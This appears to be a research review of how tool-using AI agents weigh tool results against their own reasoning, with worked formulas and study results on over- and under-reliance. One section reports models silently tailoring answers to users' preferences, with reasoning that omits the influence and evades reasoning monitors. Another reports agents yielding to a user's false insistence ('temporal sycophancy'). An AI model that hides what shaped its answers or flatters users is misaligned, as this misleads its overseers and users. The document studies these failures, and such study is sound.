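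The accuracy of the first three models hardly depended on getting the right picture. The other three did far worse with wrong close-ups than with no tool, so the loss of useful information can't be the only cause. Their reasoning often included statements that the picture didn't match the request. They kept calling the tool for new pictures and often ran out of calls before answering. Forcing an answer at that point only partly restored accuracy, so both the missing answers and the wrong pictures seem to have contributed to the drop.

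To isolate the content of a single picture, Wang and colleagues kept everything before it fixed and read off the model's answer probabilities right after it. They used the gap between the correct option $y^*$ and the most probable wrong one:

$$g = P(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} P(y).$$

The influence of a picture is then $g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{wrong}}$, the gap after the real close-up minus the gap after the wrong one. On V*, it averaged 0.05 in DeepEyes, 0.06 in Mini-o3 and 0.20 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In DeepEyes, the gap grew by 0.41 after a real close-up and by 0.36 after a wrong one, so nearly 90% of the gain occurred even without the relevant picture. Deciding where to zoom may itself have helped the model, or receiving any reply may have made it more confident.

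Mini-o3's reliance on its tool looks small by one measure and large by another, and neither measure is enough alone. The average influence per picture was only 0.06, but accuracy fell by 64 points when all the pictures were wrong. A single wrong picture usually changed the answer probabilities little, while a series of them led the model to wrong answers.

Low influence can also mean that the model had already seen enough to answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was above 0.95 before 64% of the calls, and the pictures those calls returned had almost no effect. For the remaining calls, the average influence was 0.55. Wang and colleagues classify 71% of this model's runs as "calling without looking", about the same as the 73% for DeepEyes. The label fits DeepEyes better, since the pictures it got back had little influence even when it was unsure (0.10 on average).

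Wrong answers can also depend on tool results. *CARE-3D* (2026) examined 317 errors that an agent made on questions about 3D scenes before it was trained with reinforcement learning. When the experimenters masked the tools' evidence, 103 of the wrong answers stayed the same. The other 214, about two thirds, changed, so the evidence had influenced them.

### Changing facts in medical records

Experiments like these don't require access to a model's internals if the outcome is a written answer. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 224 cancer cases. He changed one kind of fact in each patient record, such as a biomarker, a failed treatment or a past operation. He specified in advance how the model's treatment recommendations should change in response, then compared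 the recommendations before and after. A model judge gave 1 point for the right change, 0.5 for acknowledging the new fact without acting on it and 0 otherwise. The average is the Causal Sensitivity Score.

This sensitivity score measures more than influence, since a recommendation that changes in the wrong direction earns nothing. With the whole record in the prompt, the models scored between 0.309 (GPT-5.4) and 0.473 (Grok 4.20). They responded fairly well to news that an earlier treatment had failed (0.58 to 0.87) but hardly at all to changes in surgical history (0.04 to 0.17). GPT-5 ranked first on agreement with expert recommendations but fourth on sensitivity, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on agreement and first on sensitivity. With only six models, however, the negative correlation between the two rankings could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.36$).

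Turk then repeated the surgery test with agents that had to open sections of the record through a tool, so the altered fact reached the model as a tool result. On up to 100 cases per model, five of the six models scored 2.5 to 20.3 points higher than they had with the record in the prompt, but the highest score was still only 0.273. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although it looked up surgical procedures about as often as the others. Turk suggests that it found the information but failed to respond to it. The tool also divided the record into sections and limited how much text each call returned, so the gains may not come from tool use itself.

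The surgery scores probably exaggerate the problem. The edits often changed one entry but left other parts of the record that still implied the original history. A model that treated the altered entry as a clerical error would score 0, even if that was the sensible reading. An agent that weighs a tool result against the rest of its evidence shouldn't always follow an isolated change. Medical professionals checked 49 of the surgery cases and judged 29 incoherent. Scores were still low in the coherent cases, but that sample is small.

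### Rewriting the reasoning

Researchers can edit an agent's own reasoning in the same way. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and let the agent, based on the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, generate the rest again. The answer stayed essentially the same on 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but on only 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh concludes that in factual tasks the reasoning has little effect on the answers, which the model recalls from training.

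That conclusion goes too far. Khanzadeh observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. In those cases, the answer may have depended entirely on the corrected reasoning. The sample is also unclear, because the paper mentions both 500 questions and 30 pieces of reasoning. The three percentages can't come from 30, because rates that round to 96%, 92% and 20% require at least 23, 12 and 5 cases, or 40 in total.

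*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses self-correction by sampling many continuations instead of making one edit, which gives a distribution of answers with and without a given sentence. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to remove because the model tended to write them again in some form, but they had large effects once they were fully removed. A single edit can therefore underestimate how much a sentence matters.

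*Computation, Not Memory* avoids self-correction by replacing all of the latest reasoning and immediately asking for the next action. Its agents have to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether the first observation listed a certain file as locked. They had the model reason about each version, then swapped the reasoning between the two.

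The observation stayed in the context, but it affected the action almost entirely through what the model had written about it. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. Given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). With the same swap, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. Changing the history but keeping the reasoning altered the decision in at most two pairs.

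In a harder version, an event had changed the lock since the first observation. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving a locked file in 39 of 122 pairs instead of 4. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap raised the count only from 7 to 12 of 303, because neither set of reasoning often led to a move. The model made 12 moves with one set and 7 with the other, whichever history it saw, so this result is consistent with Qwen3-8B's.

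The content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation from writing it. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. Its own reasoning reduced this to 6%, while a row of dots of the same length left it at 47%. A correct table of all locks, placed directly before the command, reduced it only to 32%. The task was small and artificial, and it was tested on only two models from one developer, but the results suggest that a model sometimes needs to reason about a correct tool result before acting on it.

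The two sets of experiments are compatible. Khanzadeh's questions often concerned well-known facts, which a model can recover from memory after a misleading start. The state of the locks appears only in the context, so the model cannot recall it that way. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) found a similar difference in a pilot study that altered the model's hidden states to estimate how much of the effect on an answer passes through the written reasoning. The estimate was near 0 for many factual questions and up to 0.56 for some logic problems.

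Neither kind of experiment directly shows whether reasoning makes an answer better grounded. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* sets out a design for that question. With the tool evidence $E$ fixed, it compares the probability that the evidence supports the final answer under the original reasoning $r$ and under an alternative $r'$, which may be edited or missing:

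$$P(\text{grounded} \mid E, r) - P(\text{grounded} \mid E, r').$$

A positive difference would mean the reasoning helped the agent stick to its evidence, and a negative difference would mean the reasoning led the agent to depart from it.

### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Information can be present and readable in a model without affecting its next action. Asking the model about the information, or finding it in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), therefore doesn't show that it shaped the answer. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the lock on a log file 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the last explicit statement about the file was that it was locked, and nothing had changed since. Yet when the researchers asked the model about such unchanged files in similar prompts, its answers were almost perfect.

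To look for the reason, they ran the model on one version of a history and replaced some of its activations with those from the other version. The model's answer to a question about the lock depended mostly on activations at the question's tokens. The action depended more on activations across the earlier history, and replacing those in Qwen3-8B moved the action up to 57% of the way towards the other version's value. Asking an agent whether it remembers a tool result is therefore a poor test of whether it acts on the result.

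A classifier trained on the activations didn't add much either. For Qwen3-8B, it identified the state of the locks with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that saw only which words occurred in the text. Even a much higher score would have shown only that the activations contained the information. Testing whether that information influenced the action would still require changing it and seeing whether the action changed.

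### Does the written reasoning report the influence?

A model's reasoning can leave out information that shaped its answer, so reading it can't replace these experiments. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether such omissions depend on where the information comes from. Their test, FACE-Eval, presents questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with a cue about which way the user leans. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers wrote in advance. Some cues state the preference, while others leave the model to infer it from emails or browsing history.

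One model judge read only the reasoning and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. Another pass of the same judge read only the answer and decided whether it took the user's side. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning reports the decision, the share that follow it silently is

$$u = f(1 - v).$$

For example, if half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning discloses this in 80% of those cases, $u$ is 0.1. If that share falls to 20%, $u$ rises to 0.4.

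All 15 open-weight models reported the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in $v$ ranged from 0.08 in GLM 5.2 to 0.77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge from another developer gave higher values of $v$ for every model but reproduced the main findings. Models were also less likely to report a preference they had to infer.

These numbers don't show how much the cues changed the answers. Across the conditions, 43 to 58% of the answers matched the cue. Each scenario comes with cues for both sides, so a model that took the same side whatever the cue would also match about half the time. If tool cues had less influence than user cues, more of their matches would be coincidences, with no influence to mention in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm side without a cue, and they say that their measure doesn't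 test causation. Comparing a model's answers to opposite cues in the same scenario would show how much the cues changed its answers.

Instructions helped only a little. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in silent following between tool and user cues in seven of the 15 models, though in Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because silent following of user cues rose. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. The gap also matters when another model monitors an agent. When GPT-5.6-Luna acted as the monitor, seeing the reasoning gave it a detectable advantage for cues in user messages but not for cues in tool results.

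An influence can shape a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. *Thought Branches* found that unmentioned hints nudged the reasoning a little at a time, and that the effect persisted after the researchers removed the hint. A tool result could influence the reasoning in the same way, and a reader who checked only for mentions of it would miss that influence.

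## When reasoning and a tool result disagree, which does the agent follow?

Agents can wrongly follow either their own reasoning or the tool result, and which error is more common depends on the model, the tool and how the disagreement arose. Some models trained to solve mathematics problems with code kept their own wrong answer after the code had printed the right one. In other experiments, models gave up a right answer when researchers falsified the tool result.

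### Under-reliance and over-reliance

When an agent's reasoning and a tool result give different answers, the outcome depends on which is right and which the agent follows.

| | Agent follows the tool | Agent follows its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, own reasoning wrong | right answer | under-reliance |
| Tool wrong, own reasoning right | over-reliance | right answer |
| Both wrong | wrong answer | wrong answer |

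The bottom row applies only to questions with more than two possible answers, because reasoning and a tool result that disagree on a yes-or-no question can't both be wrong. The table also covers only cases where the tool returned a result, because an agent that invents a value after a tool fails has neither followed the tool nor overruled it.

For a yes-or-no question, there is a simple standard for what the agent should do. Suppose its own reasoning is right with probability $p$, the tool is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so

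$$P(\text{tool right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$, the tool is right in $0.36 / 0.42$, or about 86%, of disagreements. The agent should then follow the tool every time they disagree, though it will be wrong in 14% of those cases, so an agent with perfect judgement can still show some over-reliance. If the agent is nearly certain, with $p = 0.99$, the same tool is right in only about 8% of disagreements, and the agent should overrule it.

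Errors often aren't independent. An agent that misreads a problem may make the same mistake in its reasoning and in the program it runs. If $r$ is the probability that both are right, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{tool right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{q - r}{p + q - 2r},$$

which is above one half whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. Shared errors change how strongly a disagreement favours one side, but not which side it favours. The harder problem for an agent is that $p$ and $q$ vary from question to question and it has to estimate both.

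### Ignoring a correct calculation

The main evidence for under-reliance on tools comes from mathematics. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning to write and run Python code as they reason. A judge model checked more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the reasoning and the code's output. Between 40 and 60% of the solutions with wrong answers contained a contradiction, and in over half of the contradictions the model followed its own reasoning.

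In one problem, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four datasets.

These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model ignores a correct tool result. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, and correct code contradicts its reasoning in 100 of them. It follows the code in 90 of those cases and its own reasoning in the other 10. If it gets 50 problems wrong in total, those 10 make up 20% of its errors, even though it ignored the code in only 10% of the conflicts. The category could also include cases where the model misread or miscopied the output,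 because the judge was instructed to assess whether the code's output was correct, not whether the model had rejected it.

When a model's reasoning conflicts with the output of a code tool, both are partly the model's own work, because it wrote the program. Python rarely miscalculates, but the model may have written the wrong program. Here $q$ is mostly the chance that the program is right, so the model may have good reason to doubt the output. One prompt also encouraged doubt. It described the result to the SimpleTIR models as "only auxiliary" and let them choose whether to believe it. Belief inertia, the tendency to keep an earlier conclusion when new evidence arrives, could also contribute.

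The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose estimates how far to trust each result from the model's confidence in its code. For a block of $n$ tokens, the program takes the probability $m_i$ of the most likely token at each position and computes the geometric mean:

$$\mathcal{C} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i \right)^{1/n}.$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ is at least 0.96, the program inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that expresses confidence in the code and tells the model to believe the result. Otherwise it inserts one that expresses doubt and suggests improving the code or changing the line of reasoning.

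This raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. SimpleTIR-7B improved by 16.6 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, but by only about 2 points on average on the other four. The threshold matters more than the inserted encouragement. Although the models had ignored correct results, accuracy fell sharply when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model trusted every result. It also fell when they set the threshold very high.

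### Adopting a false result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the opposite error by falsifying tool results. They gave 14 models a web search, a Python executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents on request). They changed only the part of each tool's genuine result that mattered for the answer. A search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one. A summary might describe the Transformer architecture as built on convolution instead of attention. For arithmetic, they multiplied or divided the output by a factor of up to 2 and reversed its sign in half the problems.

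The adoption rate is the share of runs with a falsified result in which the agent includes the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only for items that the model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. It measures over-reliance more closely, because the model has shown that it can answer these items correctly by itself.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
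|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents still adopted some cruder falsehoods. They adopted an unrelated search answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, in 12.6% of runs, and an invented name or impossible value in 36.9%. When code output was wrong by a factor of between 2 and about 100, they adopted it in 24.5% of runs. Four more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each adopted about half of the plausible false search answers on a subset of the questions, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

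Following a false result can be reasonable. Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic problems right in its head and Python gets 99.9% right. By the formula, Python is right in about 99% of their disagreements. The experiment made the tool wrong every time without telling the agent, so an agent with sensible expectations would have failed. The search experiment also put the agent at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from everything the agent could find, so searching again only produced more apparent confirmation. When a fact may have changed since training, the purpose of searching is to replace memory with the result.

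Some failures are harder to excuse. The override rate for search stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false results. A reversed sign is also easy to spot in simple arithmetic, but agents still adopted some of those outputs, though less often.

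Some agents noticed a conflict but still adopted the false tool output. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of the runs in which they adopted false code output, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 64 to 73% of those runs. The rates for two GPT models were much lower, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave such remarks out. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning to the user, and most of those answers came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

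How the content reached the model made a large difference for code and very little for the other tools. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations that arrived as tool results, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs and 3.8% when they appeared under a context heading. The models adopted false search content slightly more often under the other two presentations than as a tool result. The conditions also differed in which tools the agent could use and how the exchange was structured, so the label "tool result" may not explain the whole gap.

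### What reduces adoption

Yang and colleagues tested three extra instructions on six models. They measured how often the models adopted false tool results. They also measured accuracy when the results were correct, because an agent could avoid adopting false results by distrusting every result.

| Added instruction | False search results adopted | False summaries adopted | False code output adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Accuracy with correct summaries |
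|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

Asking for a comparison with prior knowledge reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also led to under-reliance, lowering accuracy by 3 to 4 points when the tool was right. Asking for verification had a smaller effect on those two tools but did not cause that loss of accuracy. The experiment probably underestimates the benefit of verification, because the extra calls went to the same falsified tool. An agent that could check one source against another would have a better chance of finding the truth.

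Labels on search results helped less. Naming a source lowered average adoption from 75.4% to between 71.1% and 72.4%, with little difference between Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit and X. Some of the drop may therefore come from the accompanying instruction to consider the labels. Average adoption was 74.9% when results were labeled "high" reliability and 70.3% when they were labeled "low", a difference of only 4.6 points.

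Training was no more effective. Showing models examples of agents that resisted false results raised adoption of such results in two of three models. Training on pairs of responses, with the resistant one marked as better, lowered adoption in all three, but by at most 4.7 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two.

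A simple classifier could detect from a model's activations, almost without error, whether the model had just read a true or a false calculation. The researchers also pushed the activations in the direction that separates the two. This generally made the models adopt false results less often, but a moderate push clearly improved accuracy in only one of three models, since an agent can reject a false number and still fail to produce the right one. The strongest push also lowered all three models' accuracy when the code was correct.

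### Errors that nobody planted

Tools also return wrong results in ordinary use. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,229 runs by three agents that answer questions about satellite and aerial images, based on GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Depending on the benchmark, 22.7 to 41.3% of the tasks that relied on a tool result included a wrong result from a tool that had run without an error message. In 82.0 to 93.2% of those tasks, the mistake led to a wrong final answer. In one case, a tool meant to outline small vehicles included a swimming pool and returned an area of 507 square metres, when the acceptable range was 29 to 36.

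Not all of this is strictly over-reliance, since an agent that can't measure an area by eye may have had no right answer of its own to abandon. But the study does show that agents pass on natural errors at least as readily as planted ones.

The proposed remedy requires each tool to return evidence of how it arrived at its result, such as the outline it drew. A verifier then decides whether to accept the result, ask for more evidence or reject it. The verifier also sees the tool's record on the same type of task, which amounts to an estimate of $q$. These checks reduced the share of errors that reached the answer by 21.3 to 25.9 points compared with the same agent without them. That is a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues got from reliability labels, perhaps because the agent could inspect the evidence and not just a label, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to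 be sure.

### Deferring to a better predictor

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested agents whose tool was a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item partly by its connections to other items. The agent had to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects from its title and abstract, while the network could also use the citations between papers. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6 to 99.2% of the time, and the same answer as it gave without any tool only 17 to 37% of the time.

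Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference, but most of the deference to the network was justified. They sorted papers by how many neighbours in the citation graph had the same subject.

| Neighbours with the same subject | Model alone | Network | Perfect choice among three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 41% |
| 30 to 70% | 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 93% |

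The network was more accurate than the model alone in every group, so following it by default was sensible. The last column shows the accuracy of an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever any of three agents gives one: the agent with the network, an agent without tools, and an agent that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers. Wang and Vemuri treat the gap of 12 to 22 points as the accuracy lost through deference. The gap overstates this loss, because the selector knows the right answer in advance and the agent with the network could not use the lookup tool.

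Their attempts to build a realistic selector support this reading. One rule switched to the lookup agent when a paper's labelled neighbours mostly agreed. It raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the group with the most similar neighbours, but lowered it in the other two groups and gained nothing overall. The best estimates from four signals available at the time of answering recovered between a sixth and a third of the gap. Much of the information needed to decide when to overrule the network may not have been available.

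The agent usually skipped an obvious check, the network's anomaly score, which was meant to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong. It could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made one call, read the predicted subject and answered. Its standing instructions told it to consult its tools before answering, which explains why it called the network but not why it stopped after one call. Repeating the experiment with 7B agents on Wikipedia articles about computer science gave nearly the same agreement, 96 to 100%.

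### How sure the model was beforehand

A model's confidence in its own answer should affect how much a tool result changes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, turn this idea into a theorem and test it on multiple-choice questions, with Python and Wikipedia as tools. Let $\eta$ be the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, that the model gives the correct option before using the tool, and let $\nu$ be the log-odds that the tool result would lead to. If the tool receives a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the revised log-odds are

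$$\rho = \eta + \lambda(\nu - \eta).$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is at least as large as the average of $\nu$, the weight that minimises the expected logarithmic loss is 0. This means a model shouldn't revise a belief that is already at least as good as what the tool would give it on average. An agent can't apply this rule directly, because both quantities refer to the correct option, which it doesn't know. The rule also places the revised belief between the model's original belief and the one the tool would give it, even though two independent sources that agree should leave the agent more confident than either would alone.

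The experiments broadly fit the prediction. When Qwen3-Coder-30B's prior belief in the correct option was no stronger than the estimated support from the tool, using the tool raised that option's probability by 22.7 points on average. When the prior belief was stronger, using the tool lowered the probability by 11.3 points, and 15.2% of cases changed from a right answer to a wrong one. Only 0.5% of cases in the first group did, but this is partly because an answer that starts out wrong can't change from right to wrong.

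Chance could also explain some of the harm, because a very high probability has more room to fall than to rise. To check this, Zhao and colleagues randomly reassigned the observed changes among questions from the same dataset and of similar difficulty. In the group with strong prior beliefs, the probability of the correct option fell from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of cases after this shuffling, compared with 15.3% in the real data. The difference is well beyond chance, but the shuffled changes still produced about two thirds as many reversals as the real ones.

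A tool can also do harm when its result is correct, so an agent that does worse with a tool than without one hasn't necessarily trusted the tool too much. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The model at first correctly picked an option that combined two equivalent expressions, with a probability of 0.99. Python confirmed that both equaled 98,770. The model then switched, with equal certainty, to an option that gave only the number, because it seemed more direct. In a human review of 240 wrong answers given after tool use, 15.0% involved a correct result that the model had misapplied to the options. In another 34.6%, the model incorporated tool evidence even though it contradicted the answer.

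Zhao and colleagues put the same misleading clue into different prompts to separate the effect of its content from that of its presentation. They used questions that the model answered confidently and correctly without the clue, but on which a tool had already misled it. Averaged over three models, the clue reversed the answer in 49.8% of cases when presented as a tool result, 44.1% when presented as plain context, and 69.2% when framed as reflection. Adding a caution about the clue's authority to the tool version reduced reversals to 19.1%. Because the cases were selected for their vulnerability, only the differences between these rates are informative. They suggest that inviting a model to reconsider can cause more reversals than labeling the clue as a tool result.

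The remedy in this study, called CASE, runs the model with and without the tool and weighs the two answers by certainty. It computes certainty from how concentrated the final probabilities are over the options $\mathcal{A}$:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. On questions where the two runs disagreed, CASE was right 34.0 to 39.2% of the time, compared with 20.9 to 29.2% for an existing method that also weighs answers by confidence. When only the run without the tool was right, CASE kept its answer in 60 to 81% of cases. When only the run with the tool was right, it chose that answer in 51 to 71%.

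These numbers also let us estimate how often both sides are wrong, which is the bottom row of the reliance table. For the 30B model from Nvidia, CASE chose correctly in about 71% of the disagreements where one side was right, and in 39.2% of all disagreements. One side was therefore right in about $0.392 / 0.71$, or 55%, of all disagreements. In the other 45%, both were wrong, so no rule for choosing between the tool and the model's own reasoning could help.

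### Stronger models and unreported conflicts

Greater capability doesn't reliably protect against either error. Wang and Vemuri found that agreement with the network rose from about 60% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% in one with 7 billion. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. Letting a model reason at length also helped. In Qwen3-30B, it reduced how often the model adopted plausible false search answers from 81.9% to 63.1%.

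This difference partly reflects ability. The 1.5B model did worse than the network it consulted, so some of its apparent independence was error, while the 7B model could at least pass on a good prediction correctly. Wang and Vemuri also tested only one family of small models, and the network's predictions were usually more accurate than the model's own.

More accurate agents may be less likely to admit that their evidence was in conflict. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared five combinations of a model and an agent program on questions where the model's memory contradicted the evidence or where sources contradicted each other. The fitted share of wrong answers that acknowledged any uncertainty fell from about 38% where accuracy was lowest to under 10% where it was highest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the best at recognising conflicts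 during a run, but its wrong answers often didn't mention them.

Instructing agents to name unresolved conflicts considerably changed how often their wrong answers acknowledged one. For GPT-5 on MoNaCo, a benchmark of questions that require many lookups, the share rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Each model ran in its own agent program, except for two Qwen models that shared one, so differences between models could come from either the model or the program.

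The study also suggests that a confident false memory doesn't stop every agent from finding the right answer. In the tests with live tools, Sun and colleagues picked out questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly from memory. If confidence made agents resist evidence, accuracy on these questions should have been lower than on the others. GPT-5 was less accurate on them in the MoNaCo benchmark (30.1% versus 50.2%), but Claude Code was more accurate on them in GAIA (81.8% versus 56.0%). The two groups contained different questions, and some groups were small, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

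### The kind of conflict and pressure from the user

The same agent can handle one type of conflict well and another badly. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks in three settings. In the first, a simulated user stated something false about the world, such as that sushi comes from Korea. In the second, a shop customer's name didn't match the account found through their email address. In the third, an assistant found both a current and an outdated record for the same contact. The agent had to notice the conflict and avoid acting on the wrong information.

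Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 79.7% of the tasks with outdated records but only 7.0% of those with false statements about the world. MiniMax-M3 succeeded in about 67% of each, but only 38.0% of the tasks with mismatched identities. A model's score on one kind of conflict is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. Each model attempted each task once, so small differences aren't meaningful, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

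A user can also lead an agent to disregard a tool result. In one task, the database marked a phone number as no longer in use, and some models correctly concluded that it had expired. When the simulated user insisted on the old number, GPT-5.1 and others used it anyway. Lyu and colleagues call this "temporal sycophancy", but they don't report how often it occurred. In this case, the agent's reasoning agreed with the tool result, and the user overrode both. Many of the benchmark's tasks have this form, so its success rates are a poor measure of whether agents prefer their own reasoning to their tools.

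### Differences that remain unexplained

The sharpest contrast is between two studies of the same tool. Xu and colleagues found mathematics models that often overruled correct code, while Yang and colleagues found models that accepted false output from code even when they could have solved the problem alone. The tasks may explain the difference. A program for a hard mathematics problem may be faulty, so the model has reason to doubt its output, whereas a single sum or logarithm is easy to program and the output is normally right. An agent that followed the rational standard would therefore lean towards its own reasoning on the hard problem and towards the tool on the simple calculation. But neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also used different models, prompts and measures. Xu and colleagues counted failures among wrong answers, while Yang and colleagues counted how often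 models adopted a false result among all runs that contained one.

Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4-nano solved about the same share of the arithmetic problems without a tool (93.0% and 93.6%), but Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the false outputs and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. Arithmetic ability can't explain that gap. Nor does Muse Glimmer resist false results in general, since it adopted 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. Differences in training might explain the gap, but no experiment here isolates them.

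Measuring both errors on the same questions would help. A researcher could record each model's answer without the tool, let the tool make its natural mistakes, and count every disagreement, including those that ended in a right answer. Repeating the same questions with tools of different known reliability would show whether agents adjust their trust to $q$ or favor one side regardless of it.

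## Why do agents pass over evidence already in their context?

An agent can ignore a tool result without arguing against it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find one. The agent writes nothing that acknowledges the evidence, unlike the mathematics models that preferred their own answer in an open conflict.

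Researchers have proposed four explanations. The agent may fail to update a belief it already holds, follow a mistaken thought it has written down, judge the evidence correctly without acting on that judgment, or lose track of the evidence in a long record. Interventions support the first three to different degrees, while the fourth is mostly inferred from failed runs.

### A belief that does not change

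Wang and colleagues worked with ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which the environment's replies serve as tool results. To find out what an agent took to be true at a given moment, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key was in the box. They then compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token. Because a model may lean towards one answer whatever has happened, they subtracted the same difference measured without any history:

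$$\beta = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token, $h$ is the history and $q$ is the question. The final measure is $\beta$ if the true answer is "yes" and $-\beta$ if it is "no", so a negative value means the history shifted the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose there is a knife on the table, so the true answer is "yes", but "no" scores 1.5 higher than "yes" with the history and 0.5 higher without it. The measure is then $-1.5 + 0.5 = -1.0$.

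Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored the result it had just received. When they applied the probe, the measure was near zero before the agent acted, strongly negative after it acted but before the result arrived, and slightly less negative after the result. They call this belief inertia. On their account, the agent forms an expectation as it acts and keeps it even when the result contradicts it.

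The final negative value is less informative than it looks, because a wrong belief at that point was almost guaranteed. The researchers had selected cases in which the agent's next thought ignored the result, and in a separate check the probe's answer matched the agent's next thought over 90% of the time. The new finding is that the wrong belief was already there before the result arrived. Probing cases in which the agent did take in the result would show whether a wrong expectation makes an agent more likely to ignore the result.

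An intervention gives stronger evidence. When the researchers added a description of the household's true state to the history, the measure turned positive and the agents completed clearly more tasks. So the agents could act on the fact once it was stated plainly. This doesn't show why they had missed it, because a plain restatement would help both an agent that clings to an expectation and one that reads carelessly.

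A long context doesn't explain most of these cases. When the history was cut to its latest two turns, which included the contradicting result, agents still passed over that result in 95% of the cases.

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down what it expected from its last action, compare that with the actual result, and write a new description of the situation, which replaces most of the history in the next turn. The table shows success rates on tasks in settings the trained models had not seen. VirtualHome is another household simulation, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

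| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
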